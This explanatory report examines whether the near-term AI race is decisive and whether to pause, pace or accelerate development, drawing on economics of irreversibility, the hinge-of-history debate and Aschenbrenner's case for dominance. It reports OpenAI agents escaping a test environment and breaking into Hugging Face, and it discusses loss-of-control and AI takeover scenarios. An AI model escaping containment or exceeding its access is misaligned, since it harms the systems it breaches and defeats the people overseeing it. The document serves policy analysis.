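# Whether the near-term AI race is decisive, and what that implies for pausing or accelerating

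## What the dispute over AI's pace is about

Governments, companies and researchers disagree about whether to stop, slow down or speed up the development of more capable artificial intelligence. Much of the dispute is about whether the current competition to build very powerful AI is a decisive race, meaning one whose result settles, for a very long time, who or what controls the future. People who think it is tend to treat the next few years as critical. Others expect AI to change the world over decades, roughly as electricity did, with many chances to correct mistakes, so they think a year's lead matters much less.

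The disagreement became public in September 2026. On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Dario Amodei, who runs Claude's maker, Anthropic, asked AI companies, including his own, to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within nine hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026), though Hassabis said the details needed working through. Four days before the essay appeared, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had argued against pausing. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, adding that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". President Trump took the same line on 13 September. He wanted to keep the American lead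 because "whoever wins AI wins", Superville and Tang reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), but he accepted some regulation, without giving specifics.

Both sides think the outcome matters enormously, but they draw opposite conclusions about speed. They agree less about the risk of human extinction. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* that Trump had dismissed that fear a few days before, saying the people raising the alarm were "bringing up things that won't happen". Some people at AI companies do fear it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. In July, 1,134 employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking the government to build the means to slow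 development.

Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, compares the companies' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each might prefer that everyone slow down but none wants to go first without some assurance that the others will not take advantage. Bessent's remark describes the same problem between countries. Some onlookers doubted the companies' sincerity. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their calls for restraint were a bid to have rules written in their favour. By November Washington and Beijing had set up a dialogue on testing models and reporting serious incidents, but *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that it included no commitment to slow development.

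### The basic terms

The *frontier* means the most capable AI models at a given time, and also the work of surpassing them. Because the frontier moves, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by what it can do, with no fixed threshold for a model's size or the computing power used to train it. The report also counts the tools and permissions that users give a model among the things that shift the boundary, so a model can become more dangerous without further training.

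*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) uses the term, would only need to perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence might exceed human intelligence by as much as human intelligence exceeds that of frogs or fieldmice. US officials have recently blurred the term's meaning. Bessent's "super intelligence" dialogue with China covers how the two countries test advanced models before release, and these are systems that companies are already building.

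AGI might lead to superintelligence, perhaps quickly, through *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better. At present AI systems do a growing share of the work, but people still direct it. In the full version that worries Martin, models build their own successors and need no human adjustments. Amodei writes that the process has been starting across the industry since roughly the summer of 2026, and OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". One of the main disagreements is over how much AI progress will accelerate between that stage and a laboratory that runs itself.

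*Loss of control* means that AI systems act against their developers' intentions in ways that people cannot stop or reverse. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses a slightly wider definition from that year's International AI Safety Report, under which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". People also use the phrase more loosely. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Martin writes that OpenAI "effectively lost control of its technology". That is true in the everyday sense, but nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small, so under the strict definition the incident is a warning about loss of control rather than a case of it. Amodei fears a swarm that behaves just as badly but is much more capable.

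A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. Even a country with the world's best economy and conventional army can't dictate terms to an opponent that can destroy its cities. As *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) explains, the holder would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation credibly. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which speaks of a "strategic monopoly" on power, suggests that AI might do this by pinpointing every hardened mobile missile launcher. The advantage also depends on how far behind the rivals are. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper by two of the triple-risk article's three authors, points out that very advanced AI might confer dominance over rivals who had only today's systems but not over rivals who were slightly behind. Coming first therefore doesn't guarantee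 a decisive win, though a slogan like "whoever wins AI wins" treats the two as the same.

*Lock-in* is a state of affairs that later generations can no longer change in practice. A decisive strategic advantage could lead to lock-in if the winner used it to stop every other AI programme and then kept it. But the winner might squander the advantage or collapse internally, in which case there would be no lock-in. Loss of control could also produce lock-in, with no human winner.

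*Diffusion*, finally, is the spread of a technology into everyday use by people, firms and governments. It tends to be slow because even a good idea has to get through procurement and production, and its users have to change their habits. Even *The Manhattan Trap*, which mainly argues against racing to superintelligence, grants that if AI spread gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the leading state would not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage.

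### Development and deployment, halting and pacing

"Slowing AI down" can mean several different policies, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind.

Development makes models more capable, while deployment puts existing models to use. A government can slow one and speed up the other. For example, it could require outside evaluators to approve the training of any model stronger than those already on sale, while paying public hospitals to adopt the models available today. OpenAI has done something similar. It paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face incident, and in early September it released a new model, GPT-6 Astra, to the public. Most of the benefits people hope for in the near term, such as better diagnosis and cheaper software, depend heavily on deployment, while most of the fears about a decisive race concern development.

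Developing AI and using it are not entirely separate. A company that uses its own models for AI research is also developing their successors, so recursive self-improvement is a problem for anyone who wants to slow development without restricting use. Commercial success also attracts the investment that pays for the next model.

Pausing also differs from pacing. A pause stops the development of more capable models for a fixed time or until certain conditions are met, while pacing keeps frontier development below its maximum speed without stopping it. If the leading companies would otherwise release a new generation of models every six months, a pacing rule might stretch the interval to a year, whereas a pause would prevent any new generation until it ended. Amodei's version of pacing, as quoted in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), would slow progress from "extremely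 fast" to "only somewhat fast".

In the September dispute, Bessent said that America could not pause, and Amodei agrees. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which he published that November, calls stopping or pausing "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build the technology first. The two men disagree over whether there is room for anything between a halt and full speed. Some people do advocate a halt, including Senator Bernie Sanders, who has pushed to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal.

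### The argument that the race leads to a bad place

One argument connects these terms and gives the whole dispute its shape. "Race to a bad place" is a fair description of it. It has three steps:

1. The first to reach very powerful AI fixes what follows, for everyone and for a very long time.
2. What anyone reaches under racing conditions is likely to be bad, and bad for the winner too.
3. So speed toward it is no gain, and policy in the next few years matters greatly.

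Taken alone, step 1 is the best reason there is to race, and Trump's slogan more or less restates it. The case for caution therefore depends on step 2. Rendall and his co-authors count three dangers in a race to superintelligence: a rival may overtake you, the race may set off a war, and people may lose control of the AI. Being overtaken is bad for the loser, so it doesn't show that winning is bad, and if anything it is a reason to race faster. War could ruin both sides before anyone had won. Only loss of control would spoil victory itself. Rendall and colleagues write that a state with a decisive advantage could replace the present anarchy among nations with a hierarchy, but an AI that escaped control "might itself become the hierarch". They also think that racing makes loss of control more likely, because competitors trying to be first have a reason to cut back on safety. If racing didn't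 add to that risk, step 2 would be an argument against building superintelligence at any speed rather than against racing in particular.

The first two steps also depend on each other. *The Manhattan Trap* mainly argues that if the assumptions that motivate a race are true, the race is extremely dangerous. If superintelligence could overcome a nuclear deterrent, rivals would have a strong motive to attack before anyone finished building it. A system that powerful would presumably be just as hard to resist if nobody controlled it. Someone who doubts that AI will be so powerful can reject this conclusion, but then has much less reason to race.

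Step 3 needs a premise that the short version omits, which is that "bad" means no better than what would happen if one competitor slowed down and another got there first. If China's government would lose control of a superintelligence just as surely as an American company would, beating China to it gains nothing. If China could keep control and would use it to rule everyone else, an American might reasonably accept some risk of catastrophe to prevent that. Bessent's "nothing else matters" is a claim about this comparison. The argument also assumes that slower development, or a joint agreement to slow down, leads to a better outcome than the race, which depends on what people would do with the extra time.

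### Four positions

The pace a person wants depends largely on which of these steps they accept. Those who want to win the race believe it is decisive and think the worst outcome is a hostile rival winning. Those who want to stop it also believe it is decisive, but think nobody yet knows how to control the AI it would produce, so frontier development should halt until somebody does. Those who want to pace it take both dangers seriously and would use part of a lead to work on safety while keeping the rest. Those who see AI as a powerful but gradual technology reject the first step and would focus on diffusion and resilience, which is society's ability to absorb and recover from harm whatever its source.

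Published surveys group the views in a similar way. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, sort expert statements into a dominance doctrine (the first to build superintelligence gains overwhelming power over everyone else), an extinction doctrine (humanity loses control of it) and a replacement doctrine (AI takes over many human tasks without overturning the economic and geopolitical order). These match winning, stopping and gradualism fairly well. Pacing has no doctrine of its own, probably because the survey classifies predictions and pacing is a policy. It suits people who give some weight to both dominance and extinction. Amadori and colleagues note that many experts hedge across the categories, and Amodei is an example. Their survey quotes his earlier writing, on turning a temporary lead into a "durable advantage", to support the dominance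 doctrine. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites him among those who take seriously the strategy of racing to a decisive strategic advantage, which the paper rejects. By September 2026 he was asking everyone to slow down, but he still wanted the United States to stay ahead.

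## How the importance of acting now depends on whether outcomes become fixed

The blogger Scott Alexander argued in his 2023 Astral Codex Ten essay *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that most technologies have no lasting winner. If anyone won the race for electricity, it was Thomas Edison, who got rich, but his descendants don't rule the world and every developed country now has electricity. Karl Benz and Henry Ford got rich from cars, but Toyota and Tesla matter as much today as the companies they founded. Alexander thinks coming first in electricity, cars or computers didn't change the overall balance of power for long.

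Alexander's main exception is nuclear weapons, which a country either has or doesn't have. A country that is behind in stealth bombers still has bombers, only slightly worse ones. Alexander thought AI was more like bombers, because a country two years behind has weaker models and can advance by stealing or copying.

Some readers thought he had the history wrong. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten noted that the American lead in cars lasted from about 1900 until the 1960s, a period that included both world wars, and that the German army still had more horses than trucks in the second. Another answered that Germany lacked trucks because it had less industry and less oil, so winning an engineering race wouldn't have helped it much. The first commenter has a point, since a country can lose a war within a few decades. But the American lead still wasn't lock-in, because German carmakers eventually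 caught up.

A small lead would be decisive, however, if AI reached a threshold at which it could improve itself without limit. In Alexander's example of such a sudden takeoff, you might go to sleep with China six months ahead and wake up to find that it has fusion power, nanotechnology and starships. But he thinks the winner would also be very unlikely to stay in control. Engineers can find their mistakes if they test an AI at one level before they build the next, but if it rewrites itself many times in a night, they have no chance to test the levels in between. So he accuses some opponents of delay of being inconsistent when they dismiss the control problem because AI is just another technology, but refuse to slow down because America has to win. Losing the race would matter little if AI were just another technology, and the main worry should be control if it is something more.

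That argument works well against people who hold both beliefs at once, but less well against someone who expects a takeoff lasting two or three years, which would be fast enough for a six-month lead to matter militarily and slow enough for engineers to keep testing. Such a person can want to win and worry only moderately about control without contradiction. Alexander also thinks it matters surprisingly little who wins a race that ends well, because a ruler with a superintelligence would have so much to give away, and so little to fear from rebels, that even Xi Jinping would have no reason to put anyone in a camp. He makes exceptions for sadists and some ideologues. People who want to beat China would say he is trusting absolute power to make rulers kinder.

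### A formula for the gain from slowing

The following formula is an illustration made for this report, and its numbers are invented. It separates the questions people disagree about when they argue over how fast to develop AI.

Gain from slowing = p(c·L_C − r·L_R) − B

- p is the chance that the race is decisive.
- c is how much slowing would reduce the chance of losing control of the AI, if the race is decisive.
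- r is how much slowing would raise the chance that a rival wins, again if the race is decisive.
- L_C and L_R are the losses from losing control and from a rival's victory.
- B is the value of the benefits that slowing would delay.

Suppose the harm from losing control is 100 and the harm from a rival's victory is 60. Slowing reduces the chance of losing control by ten percentage points, so c is 0.10, and it delays benefits worth 2. The result then depends on p and r.

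| | Gain if p = 0.1 | Gain if p = 0.5 | When slowing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.05 | −1.3 | +1.5 | when p is above about 0.29 |
| r = 0.20 | −2.2 | −3.0 | never |

When r is 0.05, the term in brackets is 10 − 3 = 7, so a higher probability p that the race is decisive strengthens the case for slowing down. When r is 0.20, the term is 10 − 12 = −2, so a higher p weakens that case.

So if the race is decisive, the choice between pausing and accelerating matters more, but that alone doesn't settle which is better. With these losses, slowing is better only if it raises a rival's chances of winning by less than about 17 percentage points. Scott Bessent and a campaigner for an international halt could agree that p is 0.9 and still disagree about r, because a halt that China joined would hardly raise its chances, while one it ignored might raise them a lot. They would probably disagree about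 L_R too. People who expect AI to spread like electricity put p so low that B outweighs everything else, so the argument about China and loss of control hardly affects their answer.

The formula leaves out the ordinary harms of AI, such as fraud and lost jobs, which slowing down might also postpone. It doesn't help estimate p, which depends on whether automated AI research would bring a sudden jump and whether the leader could keep its lead.

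Alexander's sudden takeoff scenario raises p, and his relaxed attitude about who wins makes L_R small. His pessimism about control is harder to translate into these variables. If an overnight takeoff ends in disaster whatever anyone does beforehand, slowing down doesn't help and c is zero. For c to be above zero, people have to use the extra time to learn either how to control the AI or that they shouldn't build it.

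### Keeping options open

Economists have a theory of when to wait before doing something irreversible. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher developed one version in 1974, and Claude Henry published another that year in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*. Henry considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. The planners could postpone the road and still build it later, but they couldn't bring back the forest once they had built it.

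Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the argument with two periods, which can be illustrated with made-up numbers. Clearing a forest earns 2 immediately. In the second period, the cleared land either earns 10, with a probability of 0.8, or costs 20, with a probability of 0.2, perhaps because the forest had been preventing floods. Clearing now has an expected value of 2 + 8 − 4 = 6. If the owner waits but learns nothing, clearing in the second period is worth 8 − 4 = 4, so clearing now looks better. But if the owner will know about the floods by the second period, they can choose to clear only if the news is good, which makes waiting worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. The 4 that this knowledge adds to the value of waiting is the *option value*.

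Planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages miss this value, and Henry proved that they will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they don't mind risk. But a large enough immediate gain can outweigh irreversibility. If clearing the forest earned 5 straight away instead of 2, clearing now would be worth 9, more than waiting.

Fisher stresses that waiting has this value only if the decision-maker learns something in the meantime and can still act on it. A pause in AI development would fail the first condition if nobody did safety research during it, and the second if somebody else built the system in question before the research was finished.

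That second failure makes AI a harder case than the forest, where only the owner can clear the land. Climate policy is a closer comparison. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, identifies two things that governments can't reverse, which are the money they spend on controls and the warming that happens while they wait. Some people have cited the first as a reason to postpone action until the science improves, since the controls might prove unnecessary, but postponing action allows the second.

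Racing can close off options if it produces a system that nobody can switch off, or if governments come to depend on AI too heavily to go back. Pausing can also close off options if a rival carries on and gains a decisive lead. A country that pauses alone can restart its own programme whenever it likes, but not from the same position in the race. A joint pause that each side can check avoids this problem for as long as it holds, although an agency created to enforce it might outlast the reason for it. Keeping options open therefore favours slowing if r is small, because people can build a superintelligence later but can't un-build one, but it may not if r is large, because pausing could then be the irreversible step.

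### Whether waiting teaches anything

Sometimes the only way to learn about a project is to start it. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) give the example of a company that has to drill to find out whether there is oil off the California coast. They write that when development itself produces the information, this strengthens the case for doing some of it. They thought most environmental decisions weren't like this. Biologists, for example, can study the medicinal uses of a forest's plants without felling the trees.

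Economists have since had the same disagreement about AI. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people will learn whether AI will cause a disaster as time passes, regardless of how many industries have adopted it. They also assume that some industries that adopt it early can't switch back if the disaster comes. The best policy in their model is to adopt AI slowly at first and speed up only when people are fairly sure that it is safe. The model also implies that a technology that improves faster should generally spread more slowly, because the damage it could do grows with its abilities and a short delay loses little compared with the large future gains.

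Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that regulators discover harms only when people use AI, and that wider use makes discovery more likely. For illustration, suppose AI brings benefits of 1 in each of two periods, with a 40% chance that it also does damage of 3 in each. It loses 0.2 a period on average, so a planner who expected to learn nothing would not adopt it. But if full adoption in the first period reveals whether AI is harmful, the planner can drop a harmful AI and keep a harmless one. The expected total is then −0.2 + 0.6 = 0.4, so even this pessimistic planner should go ahead. If adoption can't be reversed, the expected total is a loss of 0.4. Even then, Gans finds, a limited first round can be worthwhile for what it reveals, provided the planner isn't too pessimistic.

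Gans is mainly concerned with harms like automation, misinformation and cyberattacks. He treats the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause as a proposal to pause adoption, but the letter asked laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4. His result is therefore a better argument for deploying today's models than for building stronger ones. It also depends on there being a second period in which people can use what they learned in the first. They won't be able to if the first clear sign that they can't control an AI is that they have already lost control of it.

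People who want to keep building in order to learn have to expect warnings small enough to survive. The Hugging Face break-in was one, and it did change some minds. They also have to say how much building is needed to get the information, a question Fisher and Hanemann asked about development in general. If testing a contained model is enough, that supports running the test and perhaps nothing more.

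### Whether this is an unusually influential time

Some philosophers doubt on general grounds that anyone alive today is deciding the whole future. The debate began when the philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that "we live during the hinge of history". In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) argued that this is probably false.

William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher, writes for altruists who care mainly about the very long-run future. He measures how influential a time is by how much good a person could expect to do then by spending a given amount of resources directly, not counting what they could achieve by investing it for later. His version of the hinge claim is that people alive now are among the very most influential who will ever live, in a civilisation that goes on to include an astronomical number of people. If that is false, altruists may do better to save, since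 money earning 5% a year grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years.

The claim would be true if, as one view holds, humanity gained the power to destroy itself before the wisdom not to, and will be fairly safe if it survives this period. It would also be true on a view that MacAskill associates with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the dangers of AI. They think the first superintelligence may determine whose goals govern everything afterward, which is the first step of the race argument on a cosmic scale.

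MacAskill's first objection is that, before considering any specific evidence, anyone is very unlikely to be among the most influential people ever. Knowing nothing else about yourself, your chance of being among the hundred funniest people in Scotland is a hundred divided by the population of Scotland. Similarly, if a trillion trillion people are still to come, your chance of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion, roughly the chance of dealing three royal flushes in a row. If only a hundred trillion are to come, it is one in a hundred million. Raising that to one in ten would take evidence about ten million times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false. For a clinical trial that just reaches statistical significance, this ratio is about three, and MacAskill doubts that informal arguments about superintelligence deserve much more weight than a good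 trial.

MacAskill also finds the claim suspicious. He argues that we should distrust reasoning that puts us at the most important moment in history, just as we would distrust a shuffle that left the cards in perfect order. People have made this mistake before. More than two thousand years ago, Li Si urged the ruler of Qin to unify China at once because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". MacAskill's 2019 post *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, which grew into the chapter, lists the Reformation, the start of the Industrial Revolution and the two world wars among the other periods that must have seemed pivotal to people living through them.

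His second objection is that people's influence over the long-run future has been growing. An educated European in 1600 believed witches could summon storms and knew nothing about most threats to humanity's survival. That person would have done better to pass money on to us than to spend it on the long-run future. Since our knowledge is still improving, we may also do better to pass resources on to our descendants. This resembles the economists' case for leaving a choice to people who will know more. But the argument can't easily be used to dismiss the AI race, because later people can use their better judgement only if nobody has locked in an outcome first.

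MacAskill admits that the present is unusual in some ways. Everyone still lives on one planet, so a single group can affect all of civilisation. Growth is also extraordinarily fast. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10^19 times today's output for every atom in the galaxy, so growth has to slow at some point. People are likely to come across the technology that decides the future during a period of rapid invention, and he thinks this is the best argument against his view. But it applies almost equally to the next few centuries, so it isn't a reason to think this decade is special.

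### Replies to the argument from long odds

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill is discussing a different claim from Parfit's. Parfit thought this was a decisive time because humanity might not survive it, whereas MacAskill's version of the claim includes humanity's survival. If MacAskill's version were true, preventing extinction would not be urgent, because humanity would survive.

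Andreas Mogensen points out that the starting probability should be the average of one divided by the future population, which can be very different from one divided by the average population. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last. Then someone alive today has at least a 1 in 77,000 chance of being among the million most influential people from now on, more than ten trillion times MacAskill's figure for a galactic future. The effect is even larger for generations than for individuals, since there is at least a 10% chance that no later generation will have more influence than ours, simply because none will exist.

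MacAskill partly answered this in a note he added to the 2019 post. People who believe in lock-in or a time of perils usually think that an enormous future will probably follow if we act wisely this century. They should therefore think there is a good chance that we are at the hinge and the future is also enormous, and this combined claim is the one that is very unlikely on his argument. I think the argument still has some force against anyone confident of both claims, but much less against someone who only thinks there is a fair chance of disaster soon.

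Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, challenged the starting point differently. He proposed a prior (a probability assigned before looking at the evidence) under which people who live early in history are more likely to be the most influential. MacAskill replied that the answers would then depend on which group one chose to count, and that Ord's method would have put the most influential people in the past. He agreed there are reasons to expect early people to have more influence, but wanted to treat those reasons as evidence rather than build them into the prior.

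Mogensen also objects to how MacAskill treats the growth of influence. MacAskill compares what people could achieve by direct spending in 1600 and today, but someone deciding what to do now has to compare spending now with investing now. If both have become more effective at the same rate, the historical trend gives no reason to wait. The distinction between spending and investing is also unclear. MacAskill counts time spent recruiting altruists as investment, yet he seems to count changing a society's values as direct spending.

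MacAskill has since changed his view considerably. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he said he now takes seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. He had informally compared forecasts based on broad historical patterns with forecasts based on the details of a particular case, and the detailed ones had done better on Covid, solar power and AI. He also gave a reason for singling out the next five or ten years, which his chapter had said was missing. He said investment in AI is growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. He acknowledged that superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, mostly don't share his view.

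That weakens the claim that the evidence consists only of informal arguments, though it doesn't refute the argument from long odds. The odds also matter less for policy than they appear to. For most purposes, 500 years is a very long time for a regime to last, and believing that such a regime is possible doesn't require anyone to be among the most influential million people out of a trillion trillion.

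An outcome can also become fixed in stages. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Fin Moorhouse, describes a rapid series of hard-to-reverse decisions about issues such as new weapons, AI-enabled autocracy and the treatment of digital minds. Some of these decisions could go permanently wrong even if no single company or country wins the race.

### Where the formula breaks down

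The formula treats p as independent of what policymakers do, but p depends partly on their actions. If American officials believe that the first country to build superintelligence will rule the world, they have reason to concentrate computing power in a few projects, keep the results secret and plan to use any lead before it disappears. Chinese officials who see this have reason to do the same. Each government then has better evidence that the other is racing for dominance, and a lead becomes more likely to be decisive because its holder intends to use it that way. The effect has limits, because belief alone can't make AI improve overnight.

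A change in p can reverse the answer. In the earlier case, where r is 0.05 and p is 0.1, if a decisive race at full speed carries a 30% chance of losing control and a 20% chance that a rival wins, the expected loss is 0.1 × (30 + 12) = 4.2. Slowing lowers the chance of losing control to 20% but raises the chance that a rival wins to 25%. This reduces the expected loss from the race to 3.5, but delaying the benefits adds 2, for a total of 5.5, which is 1.3 worse than full speed. If slowing also eased the rivalry enough to halve p, the total would be 3.75, less than the 4.2 at full speed, and slowing would be the better choice. But if slowing persuaded a rival to rush for the lead, it could raise p and make slowing a worse choice.

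Very large losses cause a different problem, because they can determine the result even when the race is almost certainly not decisive. MacAskill suggested in his 2019 post that even a 0.1% chance of living at the hinge might be enough to justify working on extinction or lock-in, because so much would be at stake. Suppose p is 0.001 and both losses are a thousand times larger, so that the loss from losing control is 100,000 and the loss from a rival's victory is 60,000. With r at 0.05, slowing now gains 5. The delayed benefits hardly affect this result, although they are the only part of the sum that anyone can measure with much confidence. MacAskill writes in the later chapter that there is "no good theoretical understanding" of how to evaluate tiny probabilities of enormous value. Advocates of racing can use the same arithmetic, since slowing loses 4 if r is 0.20.

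## The case for winning a decisive race

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the fullest case for winning the race in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays he published in June 2024. He argues that AI will soon automate AI research, turning a lead of months into a huge gap in capability and then into military dominance. He wants the United States and its allies to gain that dominance first, because a dictatorship that had it might never lose it. In an interview quoted in Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, he said the stakes include "what the world order for the next century will be".

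### From a lead of months to military dominance

As Buteau outlines the argument in *Situational Awareness Is the AI Acceleration Thesis in One Place*, AI companies' models become good enough to do serious AI research by around 2027, and automated research then compresses years of progress on algorithms into months. If one country reaches that point six months before another, its AI may go from roughly matching human researchers to far exceeding them in that time. A six-month lead today means having a somewhat better model, but at that point it could mean having superintelligence when the other country doesn't.

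Aschenbrenner then applies this to weapons. In "The Free World Must Prevail", the chapter of *Situational Awareness* about China, he imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers working day and night, making a century of military progress in less than ten years. He uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological gap can do. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, and the American-led coalition had little or no advantage in numbers. But the coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's and won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

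If a century of progress takes ten years, a lead of two or three years is worth 20 or 30 years at the old rate, about the size of the coalition's lead over Iraq in the Gulf War. A six-month lead is worth only five years, which is useful but much smaller. Aschenbrenner's better-known claim, that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, therefore needs a stronger assumption, and he makes the claim only for a rapid intelligence explosion, meaning very fast recursive self-improvement. In that case, he thinks the first superintelligences might shut down older armies by hacking them, before anyone had built new weapons in large numbers.

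The Gulf War also can't show that a technological lead beats nuclear weapons, because Iraq had none, and Aschenbrenner argues for that separately. He says better sensors could find mobile launchers and even the quietest missile submarines, which are safe today because nobody can locate them. Mouse-sized drones could sabotage the weapons before launch, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every remaining missile. He thinks a lead of a couple of years would be enough, or perhaps only months if the intelligence explosion is rapid.

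Aschenbrenner cites an Iranian attack on Israel to show how far missile defence has come. The defenders reportedly stopped 99% of about 300 missiles. Against nuclear warheads, the same success rate would let three through, and three destroyed cities would be enough to deter most governments. The attacker would need a nearly perfect defence and would have to trust it without having tested it in a real war. His other examples are guesses about machines that nobody has built, so this step in his argument has much less evidence than the claim that a 20-year lead wins conventional wars.

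### Why a Chinese victory might be permanent

Dictators have always depended on soldiers and police, who can join a coup or refuse to shoot. A ruler with superintelligence could replace them with robots programmed to obey, and have AI watch every citizen for dissent. Situational Awareness concludes that this would remove nearly every way dictatorships have fallen. This prospect of lock-in is why Aschenbrenner thinks losing this race would be much worse than losing an ordinary arms race.

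He admits that he doesn't know what the Chinese Communist Party would do with so much power, and that it might leave other countries alone. But he fears the worst because of its record, including the mass detention of Uyghurs and the repression of Hong Kong. He prefers democracies because he doesn't know what the right values are, and an open society can discover that it was wrong and change course. He says he isn't simply assuming that his own side has better values.

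That is a better reason than patriotism, but it holds only if the winner stays an open society. Aschenbrenner grants that anyone with superintelligence would find it hard not to crush opposition. An army of obedient robots would remove the same checks on an American president, so people who accept his reasoning should also care a great deal about who in America commands the AI.

This argument for racing assumes that China could catch up. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought it could, by building faster and stealing more, although many people believed that American limits on chip exports had mostly ruled this out. Huawei's best AI chip seemed to give a third to a half as much performance for the money as an equivalent Nvidia chip. In the previous decade, China had also added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total.

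He expected the main American advantage to be better algorithms, which within a few years might help as much as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. But he thought the companies guarded them so badly that China could steal them. If China stole the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of an automated AI researcher, it could start an intelligence explosion straight away without training its own model, and might overtake the United States by being less careful.

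### A coalition of democracies and a Manhattan Project

Dario Amodei proposed a similar strategy in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy, since it makes propaganda and surveillance more effective. He therefore thought democracies would have to secure the advantage themselves. A coalition of them would protect its supply chain, scale up AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually do better by accepting the same bargain than by competing with a stronger opponent. Amodei has since put more emphasis on slowing frontier AI development, though he still wants to keep the lead.

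Aschenbrenner would also offer China a deal, but only once it was clear that America would win. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous weapons in return for a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference in its affairs. He thinks an earlier treaty would collapse. In the 1980s the superpowers could safely reduce their nuclear arsenals because each kept thousands of weapons, so cheating would have gained a country little. But if a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a country could win the race by secretly breaking a treaty.

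In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. The original Manhattan Project was a secret government programme, whereas the commission mainly wanted to give private AI, cloud and data-centre companies long-term contracts and prioritise their orders for supplies. Aschenbrenner expected something closer to the original, with the government running or closely directing the work by 2027 or 2028. The commission's recommendation also included no measures for keeping AGI under control, which he considers essential.

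### What American officials say in 2026

Versions of this argument are now common in Washington. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Donald Trump and Joe Biden both believed that America had to keep its lead or risk a world dominated by communist China. In June 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China getting ahead was America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). Two days later Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called America "the superhero" and China the "supervillain" (*US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn*, website of the Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). In September Bessent said that nothing else would matter if China won, which Gonzalez took as a sign of worry that Beijing was catching up (*US ramps up China rhetoric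 ahead of upcoming meeting*, 2026).

But people can want to beat China without believing in a decisive race. They may only want a general edge in technology, which makes a country richer and its army stronger even if neither side ever wins for good. Aschenbrenner counts stealth aircraft and hypersonic missiles as technologies that give this kind of edge, because a country that falls behind in one of them can make up for it elsewhere. Beall (2025) testified to the House of Representatives that America is in two races with China, a familiar one for commercial, military and geopolitical advantage and an unprecedented one to superintelligence. The Council on Foreign Relations says that who is ahead may depend on how one defines the competition, and that Americans tend to define it as a race to self-improving AGI.

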